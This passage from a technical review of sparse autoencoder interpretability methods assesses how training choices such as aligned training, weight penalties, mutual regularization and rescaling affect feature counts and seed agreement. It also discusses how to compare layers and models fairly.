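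A simple case justifies a score of 1. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no biases, and perfectly reconstructs a nonzero activation $\mathbf{x}$. Then $\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$, so $\mathbf{x}$ is a multiple $c\,\mathbf{d}$ of the decoder direction. Substituting $c\,\mathbf{d}$ for $\mathbf{x}$ gives $c\,\mathbf{d} = c\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$, which requires $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d} = 1$.

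Aligned training forces this score on every latent. Instead of training the encoder row directly, it trains a free vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ and calculates

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{v}_i + \frac{1 - \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This adds no loss term and no setting to tune. Brzozowski and Chung could train an SAE on 50 million tokens in about 13 minutes on one GPU.

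About 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Aligned training left almost none dead and improved reconstruction. It also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The stricter constraint of making the encoder and decoder identical reduced dead latents but worsened reconstruction. Bereska and colleagues used this stricter constraint in their toy-model SAEs, which may have worsened their reconstruction too.

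Brzozowski and Chung also compared TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on Gemma-2-2B, by averaging each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbor in the other run. Aligned SAEs were more similar across seeds throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the constraint removing a rotational degree of freedom, but that explanation seems insufficient. The constraint imposes one equation per latent, which leaves 2,303 of the encoder row's 2,304 dimensions free. In two dimensions, for example, an encoder row of $(1, 5)$ and a decoder direction of $(1, 0)$ have an alignment score of 1 but a cosine similarity of only 0.2.

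Some of the extra agreement may come from having fewer dead latents. The average appears to include every latent, and a dead latent is unlikely to have a close match in another run.

The alignment score correlated with autointerp in SAEs that were free to have low scores, but aligned training makes every latent score 1 by construction, so the score can no longer separate good latents from bad ones. Brzozowski and Chung don't report whether aligned training raises autointerp scores, $F$ or causal counts, so we can only infer that it improves measurement from fewer dead latents and more agreement.

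### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the SAE's weights, separate from any penalty on its activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{w}}\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\big)$$

Here $\|W\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. When many dictionaries reconstruct about equally well, the penalty is meant to steer training toward the simpler ones. In the language model experiments, decoder directions always had length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder.

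In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M from three seeds, setting $\lambda_{\text{w}} = 10^{-4}$ raised the sharing rate among live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699 at $k = 40$, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600.

The ordinary SAEs were also an unusually weak baseline. Their latents had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.32 with their nearest neighbors in another run, compared with about 0.18 for two random dictionaries of this size. Paulo and Belrose found a sharing rate of 42% in a wider SAE on a larger Pythia model.

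Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty mostly makes the dictionary smaller, and they suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. They left that comparison to future work. Until someone runs it, the simplest explanation for the extra agreement between SAEs is that they have fewer latents.

This matters for $F$ because, if the other latents never fire, the largest possible superposition ratio $\psi$ for this 512-dimensional layer falls from 32 to 3.3. The penalty may remove spurious latents or rare features that the model represents. Jedryszek and Crook didn't measure $F$ or a causal count.

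Among latents with a valid description, autointerp scores were similar with and without the penalty. All 300 sampled latents from the ordinary SAE had a valid description, compared with 185 of 300 from the regularized SAE. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it, again excluding latents with no valid description. If the 115 excluded latents count as failures, the 13.0% falls to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. That assumption is pessimistic, since nobody tried to steer with those latents, but it shows how much of the gain depends on excluding them.

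### Training several autoencoders to agree

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs in parallel and penalise them for disagreeing. (Luke Marks led this work, while Samuel Marks led the training of the Pythia-70M SAEs that Bereska and colleagues used.) For $N$ SAEs, the extra loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{A < B} \big(1 - S(A, B)\big)$$

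where $S(A, B)$ is the average, over the latents in SAE $A$, of the highest cosine similarity with any latent in SAE $B$. They also restart an SAE with new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training. They call the combination mutual feature regularization.

The paper's experiment on GPT-2 small trained five SAEs together, with $k$ between 6 and 30. The paper reports a largest improvement in reconstruction error of 21.21%, but it calculates this by dividing by the new error. Relative to the ordinary SAE, the error fell by 17.5% at $k = 6$ and rose by 8.6% at $k = 30$. All the SAEs were poor by current standards. Using any of their reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.12 to above 9. The method also requires training several SAEs to get one, and forcing SAEs with different values of $k$ to agree is questionable if they need different dictionaries.

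Another approach is to train the SAEs separately and combine them afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each direction recurs across seeds. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most repeatable directions. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had competitive SAEBench scores. An SAE built from the least repeatable directions did much worse.

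However, further training moved some latents towards less repeatable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions can help reconstruction. Choosing only repeatable latents could therefore bias $F$ by leaving out a subspace that the model uses, just because SAEs divide it differently in each training run. The paper doesn't report $F$, so this bias is only a possibility.

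Martin-Linares and Ling instead train Matryoshka SAEs one after another and pass on the most useful latents. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.
2. Score the latents in its smallest reconstruction by their activation times the gradient of the next-token loss, and take the 99th percentile over tokens for each latent.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
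4. Start a new SAE with the encoder rows of these latents frozen in place and everything else random.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven cycles, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. When they trained new SAEs around this core, results on absorption and causal editing improved, but autointerp scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. The seven cycles used 3.5 billion training tokens in total, although training a new SAE with an existing core uses no more tokens than usual.

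The 197 latents are close to a causal count because they were selected by attribution. Sarkar and Deka calculated a participation ratio of about 280 from attribution scores in the same layer, which is of the same order. But the count of 197 depends on the 90% cutoff, which latents were candidates, and the choice to keep only those in the last two sets, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Jedryszek and Crook cite the 197 latents as evidence that different methods converge on similar dictionary sizes, but their own SAE kept more than eight times as many in a much smaller language model.

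The cycles also did not find the latents independently, because the latents' encoder rows were frozen. Surviving another cycle therefore shows that a latent stayed useful, but not that training would have found it again. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling tried a random core of the same size, and the SAE almost stopped using it, which is good evidence that their original core is useful. Testing repeatability would require running all seven cycles again from a different starting SAE and comparing the two cores.

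### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Agreement between training runs is weak evidence of stability if the runs start from the same dictionary. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder direction as a weighted average of cluster centers in the activations, and their developers reported that these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run used the same cluster centers as its starting dictionary, so the decoders were identical before training began.

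They tested this on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, by pairing the latents of two runs and averaging the cosine distance between partners:

| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same shared start made it more repeatable than the archetypal SAE, and it reconstructed its inputs much better. In a separate test with different random starts, the distance from a latent to the nearest latent in the other run fell to about 0.17 for TopK SAEs but only to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs.

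Subtracting the mean activation also matters. When Brzozowski and Chung did this, the average cosine similarity between cluster centers fell from 0.36 to nearly zero. Latents that stay near a large mean can therefore look alike even if they respond to different things.

Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, something in the data is making different dictionaries converge on the same solution. This is a much better test than comparing only the finished SAEs, but it can't show that the solution is correct, because every run could converge on a solution with the same absorption.

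Marks and colleagues tested whether agreement between SAEs indicates accuracy, using synthetic activations for which they knew the true features. They generated the activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions and trained pairs of ordinary SAEs on them. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. Agreement was therefore informative, but it left about 60% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

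In many runs, about 15 latents per SAE closely matched latents in the other SAE but no true feature. These latents fired less often than the rest. Restarting bad initializations reduced their number and raised the correlation to 0.668. The full method with the penalty eliminated them and recovered more of the true features.

This is the best evidence that training SAEs to agree with each other can make them more accurate. But in the synthetic test, each SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and $k$ was set to the true number of active features. Neither number is known for a language model, and with the wrong $k$, latents that mix features can be the best solution in every run.

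A regularizer can also make runs agree by removing the same features every time. In the earlier example with 1,000 common features and 10,000 rare ones, a penalty strong enough to kill all the latents for rare features would give $F = 1{,}000$ with every seed, instead of 1,743. The common latents would still have clear descriptions, but the count would be more than 40% too low.

When SAEs are trained to agree with each other, their agreement is especially weak evidence because the loss directly rewards it. A fairer test would train two separate groups of SAEs with mutual feature regularization and compare latents across the groups. It would also help to compare the latents' effects, not only their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies this in an image model, using SAEs from five seeds and five more with random decoders for comparison.

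To find out whether a method improves $F$, researchers could train SAEs with and without it on synthetic data, then compare $F$ with the value calculated from the true features. On a language model, they could at least measure whether the method reduces the spread in $F$ between seeds. Until then, the evidence for each method is mostly indirect:

| Method | Distortion addressed | Evidence for better measurement |
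|---|---|---|
| Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK | Shrinkage | Better reconstruction than ReLU. Causal counts exist for TopK and JumpReLU, but without a correct value to compare. Autointerp barely separates the designs. Benefit to $F$ inferred. |
| Auxiliary loss for TopK | Dead latents | Fewer dead latents when combined with better initialization. Benefit to $F$, causal counts and coherence inferred. |
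| Matryoshka | Absorption and splitting | Less absorption and better causal editing. No clear gain in autointerp. Benefit to $F$ and causal counts inferred. |
| Aligned training | Dead latents and seed dependence | Almost no dead latents and more agreement between runs. Benefit to $F$, causal counts and coherence inferred. |
| L2 weight penalty | Seed dependence | Higher sharing rate with about 90% fewer live latents. Autointerp unchanged for latents with valid descriptions. Benefit to $F$ and causal counts inferred. |
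| Mutual feature regularization | Seed dependence | Better recovery of known features in synthetic data. Benefit to $F$, causal counts and coherence inferred. |
| Pooling repeatable latents | Seed dependence | Nearly the same reconstruction and competitive benchmark scores. Benefit to $F$ and causal counts inferred. |
| Distilled Matryoshka core | Seed dependence and absorption | A core of 197 latents selected by attribution, not yet repeated from another start. Lower autointerp at low L0. Benefit to $F$ inferred. |

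## How can two models or layers be compared fairly?

Bereska and colleagues trust differences between networks, but not absolute counts, when every SAE has the same settings. In the best case, an error shared by the SAEs cancels. For example, if they split every feature in two, $F$ doubles in both networks and the ratio between them stays correct. The toy networks give some support for this, since ranking them by $F$ gave roughly the right order at most of the SAE settings tested.

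The adversarial training experiments rely on this argument. Every SAE had four latents per neuron and an L1 coefficient of 0.1. $F$ as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. However, "the same settings" is ambiguous when networks differ in size. Four latents per neuron means 32 latents for a network with 8 hidden units and 2,048 for one with 512. $F$ can't exceed 32 in the small network, so part of the contrast between narrow and wide networks could come from that ceiling. Using the same number of latents for both networks would equalize the ceilings, but the SAEs would then have different numbers of latents per neuron.

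### The same penalty on activations of different sizes

Even for layers of equal width, the same L1 coefficient constrains larger activations less, and the size of the effect can be worked out exactly. Suppose the second layer's activations are exactly $c$ times the first layer's. Keep the dictionary and multiply the code and biases by $c$. Then

$$\|c\mathbf{x} - c\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|c\mathbf{z}\|_1 = c^2\left(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right)$$

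$$F(c\,\mathbf{x},\ \lambda) = F(\mathbf{x},\ \lambda / c)$$

The second line follows because the factor $c^2$ doesn't change which solution is best, and a factor common to all latents cancels from the shares. Multiplying the activations by $c$ is therefore equivalent to dividing the penalty by $c$. (This holds for the best solution. Real training runs may differ a little more, because the optimizer's step size doesn't scale with the activations.)

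Two layers that differ only in scale can appear to have different numbers of effective features. In GPT2-XL, the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. Suppose an early layer represents the two equally frequent features from the earlier example at strengths 1 and 0.2, and a late layer represents them at strengths 8 and 1.6. With $\lambda = 0.4$ in both layers, the weak latent never activates in the early layer, so $F = 1$. In the late layer, the activations are 7.8 and 1.4, so $F = 1.53$, which is 53% higher.

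The effect is stronger for JumpReLU SAEs. Their penalty depends on the number of active latents, which doesn't grow with $c$, so the equivalent penalty is $\lambda / c^2$. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that raw activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so it rescales activations to a mean squared norm of 1 before training. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so activation scale doesn't affect them in this way, but using the same $k$ for two layers assumes that both have the same number of active features per token.

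Rescaling helps but isn't always enough. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) rescaled every layer's activations to the same average length but still needed a separate penalty for each layer to get about 80 active latents. In one of the paper's models, a constant offset made up 88% to 95% of each activation's length. If the offset is the mean, the part that varies has 31% to 47% of the total length, so after rescaling, the penalty on that part is two to three times as strong as in a layer with no offset.

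A dominant PC1 causes the same problem even after centering. In the Qwen-2.5-7B layer that Delisle and Tan studied, everything outside PC1 accounts for 0.11% of the variance, so its typical length is about 3% of the total. Dividing by the total length would make the penalty on features outside PC1 about 30 times as strong as in a layer without such a direction. It is safer to subtract the mean and set PC1 aside first, then rescale what is left.

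### Matching sparsity and error

Researchers can match the L0 and error that the SAEs achieve instead of using the same settings. But at a fixed width, changing the penalty changes both L0 and error, so researchers can usually match only one of them this way. Matching both requires changing the width too, which directly affects $F$.

Layers are difficult to compare fairly because some are much harder to reconstruct than others. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It modeled the error at a given L0 as falling as $m^{-\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of latents (the SAE's width), and found that $\alpha$ varies between layers. The geometry of the activations predicted $\alpha$ for layers left out of the fit, but depth alone did not predict it reliably. In a separate test on 150 synthetic surfaces,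 the number of dimensions affected how fast the error fell with width, and curvature affected how much error remained at the largest width.

Suppose the SAEs for two layers each have 16,384 latents and the same L0, but their errors are 0.20 and 0.25. If $\alpha = 0.1$ in the second layer, its SAE needs $(0.25/0.20)^{10} \approx 9.3$ times as many latents, or about 153,000, to match the first layer's error. A higher $F$ in the second layer could then result from the extra width alone. If the second layer's error levels off above 0.20, widening its SAE will not bring the error down to 0.20.

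Matching only L0 can also bias the comparison, because the number of active features may itself differ between layers. A better approach is to train SAEs over a range of settings and plot $F$ against held-out error for each layer. If one layer's curve is higher at every error that both layers reach, their order doesn't depend on which pair of SAEs is matched. If the curves cross, the data don't support a simple ranking.

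A damaged language model can also give a lower reconstruction error than an intact one. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. When they pruned 60% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B with a method called Wanda, the FVU fell from 0.367 to 0.241, even though the pruned model could barely predict text. Its perplexity, the exponential of its average prediction loss, had risen from 64 to about 111,000.

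Borobia and colleagues also matched latents between SAEs. Only 1% to 4% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, while 50% to 80% matched between SAEs from the original and lightly pruned models. They take this gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But changing the model should not make SAEs agree more than retraining on the same model does. The SAEs from the original and pruned models probably agreed more because both used seed 0 and so started from the same weights.

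Training the SAEs from the same seed is useful for comparing two pruning methods, because it removes one source of noise from both. At 30% pruning in Gemma 2 2B, 79% of latents matched after Wanda and 21% after removing the smallest weights, and the shared seed doesn't explain that difference. The seed may help explain the same study's finding that rare latents survive pruning better than common ones. A latent that rarely fires gets few training updates, so it may stay closer to the starting weights that both SAEs share.

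### One fixed SAE and a changed model

Using one SAE for both models avoids differences in seed and training settings. It suits models that are variants of each other, such as a model before and after quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on the same text at full precision and after rounding. For every latent that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, Duan calculated the correlation across tokens between its activations before and after rounding. A latent "survives" if the correlation is above 0.9 and is "damaged" if it is below 0.5.

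| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Quantized to 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better, but almost a fifth of its latents fell below the threshold. Duan concludes that normal perplexity is not enough evidence that findings about the original model's features still apply to the quantized one.

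That conclusion is reasonable, but the Gemma evidence for it is weak. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with longer context. Borobia and colleagues measured 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the same dataset. The models use different tokenizers, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a problem in the set-up may already have been impairing Gemma. We can't infer much about normal use from a small improvement on such a poor starting point.

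The survival rates also depend on the threshold and the layer. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of latents survive with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95. Moving from layer 4 to layer 2 raises survival from 62.4% to 99.95%. Rounding errors build up through the layers, which may explain some of that gap, but differences between the two layers' SAEs may also contribute.

A fixed SAE is harder to use across layers, because one trained on layer 5 may fit layer 20 badly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead trains one SAE on several layers, after normalizing every token's activation to the same mean and standard deviation across its coordinates. This removes differences in scale between layers, but it also removes the differences in strength between tokens that $F$ normally takes into account.

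### Is the model damaged, or does the SAE no longer fit?

A latent's activations in a fixed SAE can change because the model has lost a feature or because it now represents the feature differently. In the example of the plane with three directions, suppose a change rotates the whole plane by 60 degrees, and the later layers change to match, so the model's outputs stay the same. Each feature now activates two of the old SAE's latents at half strength. $F$ is still 3, but each latent's correlation with its old activations is only 0.5 (for equally common features of strength 1). No latent survives, although a new SAE could recover all three features perfectly.

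The SAE's error would give a warning in this case, because the FVU rises from 0 to 0.25. Duan's survival measure doesn't include reconstruction error, so it can't separate lost features from a poor fit. Borobia and colleagues did measure how well published SAEs reconstruct pruned models:

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Smallest weights, 30% | 2,359 | 0.369 | 52.9 |
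| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 489 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |

One pruning method cut L0 by 41% and another raised it by 25%, so a count from the fixed SAE could rise or fall. Changes in activation scale may be part of the reason. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the developers of Gemma Scope folded their scaling constant into the released weights. The SAE is therefore calibrated for activations of the original size, and if pruning shrinks them, weak latents drop below their thresholds.

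Borobia and colleagues recommend that people who prune with Wanda keep using existing SAEs at moderate pruning levels. The last row is a reason for caution, because the FVU is still only 0.024 even though the model has practically stopped working. The error could be this low because a few directions hold most of the variance, so the error outside PC1 would be more informative.

Duan's results also fit a simpler explanation than damage to particular features. Suppose rounding adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a latent whose activation normally has standard deviation $s$. If the noise is independent of the activation, the correlation between old and new activations is

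$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 / s^2}}$$

This exceeds 0.9 only if $\sigma < 0.48\,s$, so weak latents fail first, whatever they represent. On Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. When pruning was adjusted to give a similar perplexity, the latents ranked in almost the same order by damage (rank correlation 0.98). Duan also attributes the results to signal strength. If that's right, the survival rate depends on how many weak latents the SAE has, so another SAE for the same model could give a different rate.

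Three extra measurements would help separate these explanations. The first is how much the latents change when random noise of the same size is added to the original activations. If they change just as much, the survival rate mostly measures the size of the disturbance. Duan compared the original model with itself and got a correlation of exactly 1, which tests the code but not the effect of noise.

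Researchers could also fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, then apply it to activations from different text before running the fixed SAE. In the rotated plane, this would restore every correlation to 1, because the features have only moved. Finally, they could train new SAEs on the changed model. If a feature reappears in the new SAEs and still affects the output in the same way, it isn't lost.

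### Checks that don't rely on one SAE

Some measures need no SAE at all. One is intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary locally. The TwoNN estimator calculates it from distances between neighboring points. For each point, take the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbor and $r_2$ to its second nearest. If the points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions nearby, the ratio $\mu = r_2 / r_1$ follows

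$$P(\mu \leq t) = 1 - t^{-d}, \qquad t \geq 1$$

The average of $\ln \mu$ is then $1/d$. The second neighbor is typically about 10% farther away than the first in 10 dimensions and about 65% farther in two. Multiplying all activations by $c$ leaves the ratio $\mu$ unchanged, so the measure avoids the scaling problem.

Intrinsic dimension, though, is closer to the number of features active at a time (the true L0) than to the total number of features ($F$). In the plane with three spokes, a point's nearest neighbors lie on its own spoke, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The effective rank is 2 and $F$ is 3, and all three are correct. With enough data, a layer with 1,000 features, only 10 of them active at a time and varying independently, would have an intrinsic dimension of about 10.

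Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text by treating its token vectors as a cloud of points. Their main method measures how the length of the shortest network connecting the points grows as points are added. Scientific writing averaged about 8 dimensions, encyclopedic text about 9 and fiction about 10.5. They then looked for Gemma Scope SAE latents whose total activation on a text correlated with its dimension. Latents for formal, academic prose were associated with a lower dimension, and latents for personal or narrative writing with a higher one. The listed correlations are between 0.30 and 0.43 in absolute value, so each of these latents accounts for at most about 18% of the variation in dimension.

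These results help explain what raises a text's dimension, but they don't test $F$, because the study compares dimension with individual latents and not with a feature count. They do show that two models should be compared on the same text, since a change of genre alone can change the dimension by about 30%. The choice of estimator also matters. Correlations between estimators were above 0.45, with TwoNN agreeing least with the others. The range that Pedashenko and colleagues report for well-formed text, 5 to 15, is narrow partly because they excluded texts with estimates below 2 or above 18.

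Spectral measures such as effective rank and participation ratio also don't change with scale. They take little enough compute to calculate for every layer, ideally with and without PC1. If $F$ is much higher in one layer than another but intrinsic dimension and effective rank are about the same, the layer may really have more superposition, or its SAE may have split more features, so it makes sense to check for splitting before claiming a difference.

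SAEs find describable latents even in untrained transformers, so it is useful to compare each layer with the same layer in a randomly initialized model. Suppose $F$ is 6,000 in layer A and 5,000 in layer B, but the same procedure on the random model gives 5,500 and 3,000. Layer A has the higher count, but training seems to have added only 500 there, compared with 2,000 in layer B. The random model should get the same text and preprocessing, and its SAEs need the same search over settings.

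### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Another option is to choose each layer's SAE by a common criterion. In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed treating an SAE as a way to compress activations and preferring the dictionary that gives the shortest description. Bereska and colleagues present their own measure as an extension of this idea.

To describe an activation, one has to list which latents are active and how strongly. If $k$ of $m$ latents are active and each strength takes $b$ bits, the length is

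$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k} + k\,b$$

With 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ and $b = 8$, the description takes about 1,112 bits. An SAE with 131,072 latents and the same error is better by this measure if it needs only 50 active latents (about 1,036 bits), but worse if it needs 60 (about 1,228 bits). Splitting a latent into two identical halves always makes the description longer but doesn't change the L1 penalty.

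*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used this approach to compare ordinary SAEs with ones whose latents are small groups of directions. It measured the bits needed to describe activations from the vision model DINOv3 at one fixed level of error. The grouped SAEs needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, and groups of two to four directions worked best. This fits the earlier argument that an SAE shouldn't have to divide a circle among many latents, though it's uncertain whether the result carries over to language models.

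The shortest description can still use the wrong features. In the example with two correlated features, absorption reduces the average number of active latents from 1.2 to 0.8. If each activation strength takes eight bits, that saves 3.2 bits per token. Describing which latents are active takes only about 0.25 bits more if each latent is coded separately, so absorption gives the shorter description. Description length is a good way to penalize added width, but it should be used alongside a causal test.

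### What to report

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a good example of how to report results. For Pythia-160M, it covers three widths and three sparsity levels, and reports the L0 achieved, the reconstruction quality, the agreement between seeds, and the numbers of dead and duplicated latents. The duplicates matter for counting. In one set of SAEs with an L0 of about 32, the ReLU design had about 247 duplicated latents and TopK had about 15.

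A comparison also needs a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose three seeds give counts of 5,000, 5,200 and 5,400 for one model, and 5,400, 5,700 and 6,000 for another. The second model's average is 500 higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −80 to 1,080. Because the interval includes zero, three seeds are too few to establish a difference of that size. The interval covers only variation between seeds and doesn't account for bias from unequal scale or fit.

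A paper that claims one model or layer has more features than another should report at least:

- the difference at several widths and L0 values, with the L0 each SAE actually achieved and how the activations were rescaled;
- results from several seeds per model, and whether the models shared those seeds;
- error on held-out text for every SAE, including a fixed SAE's error and L0 on the changed model;
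- an interval for the difference or ratio, based on both seeds and samples of text.
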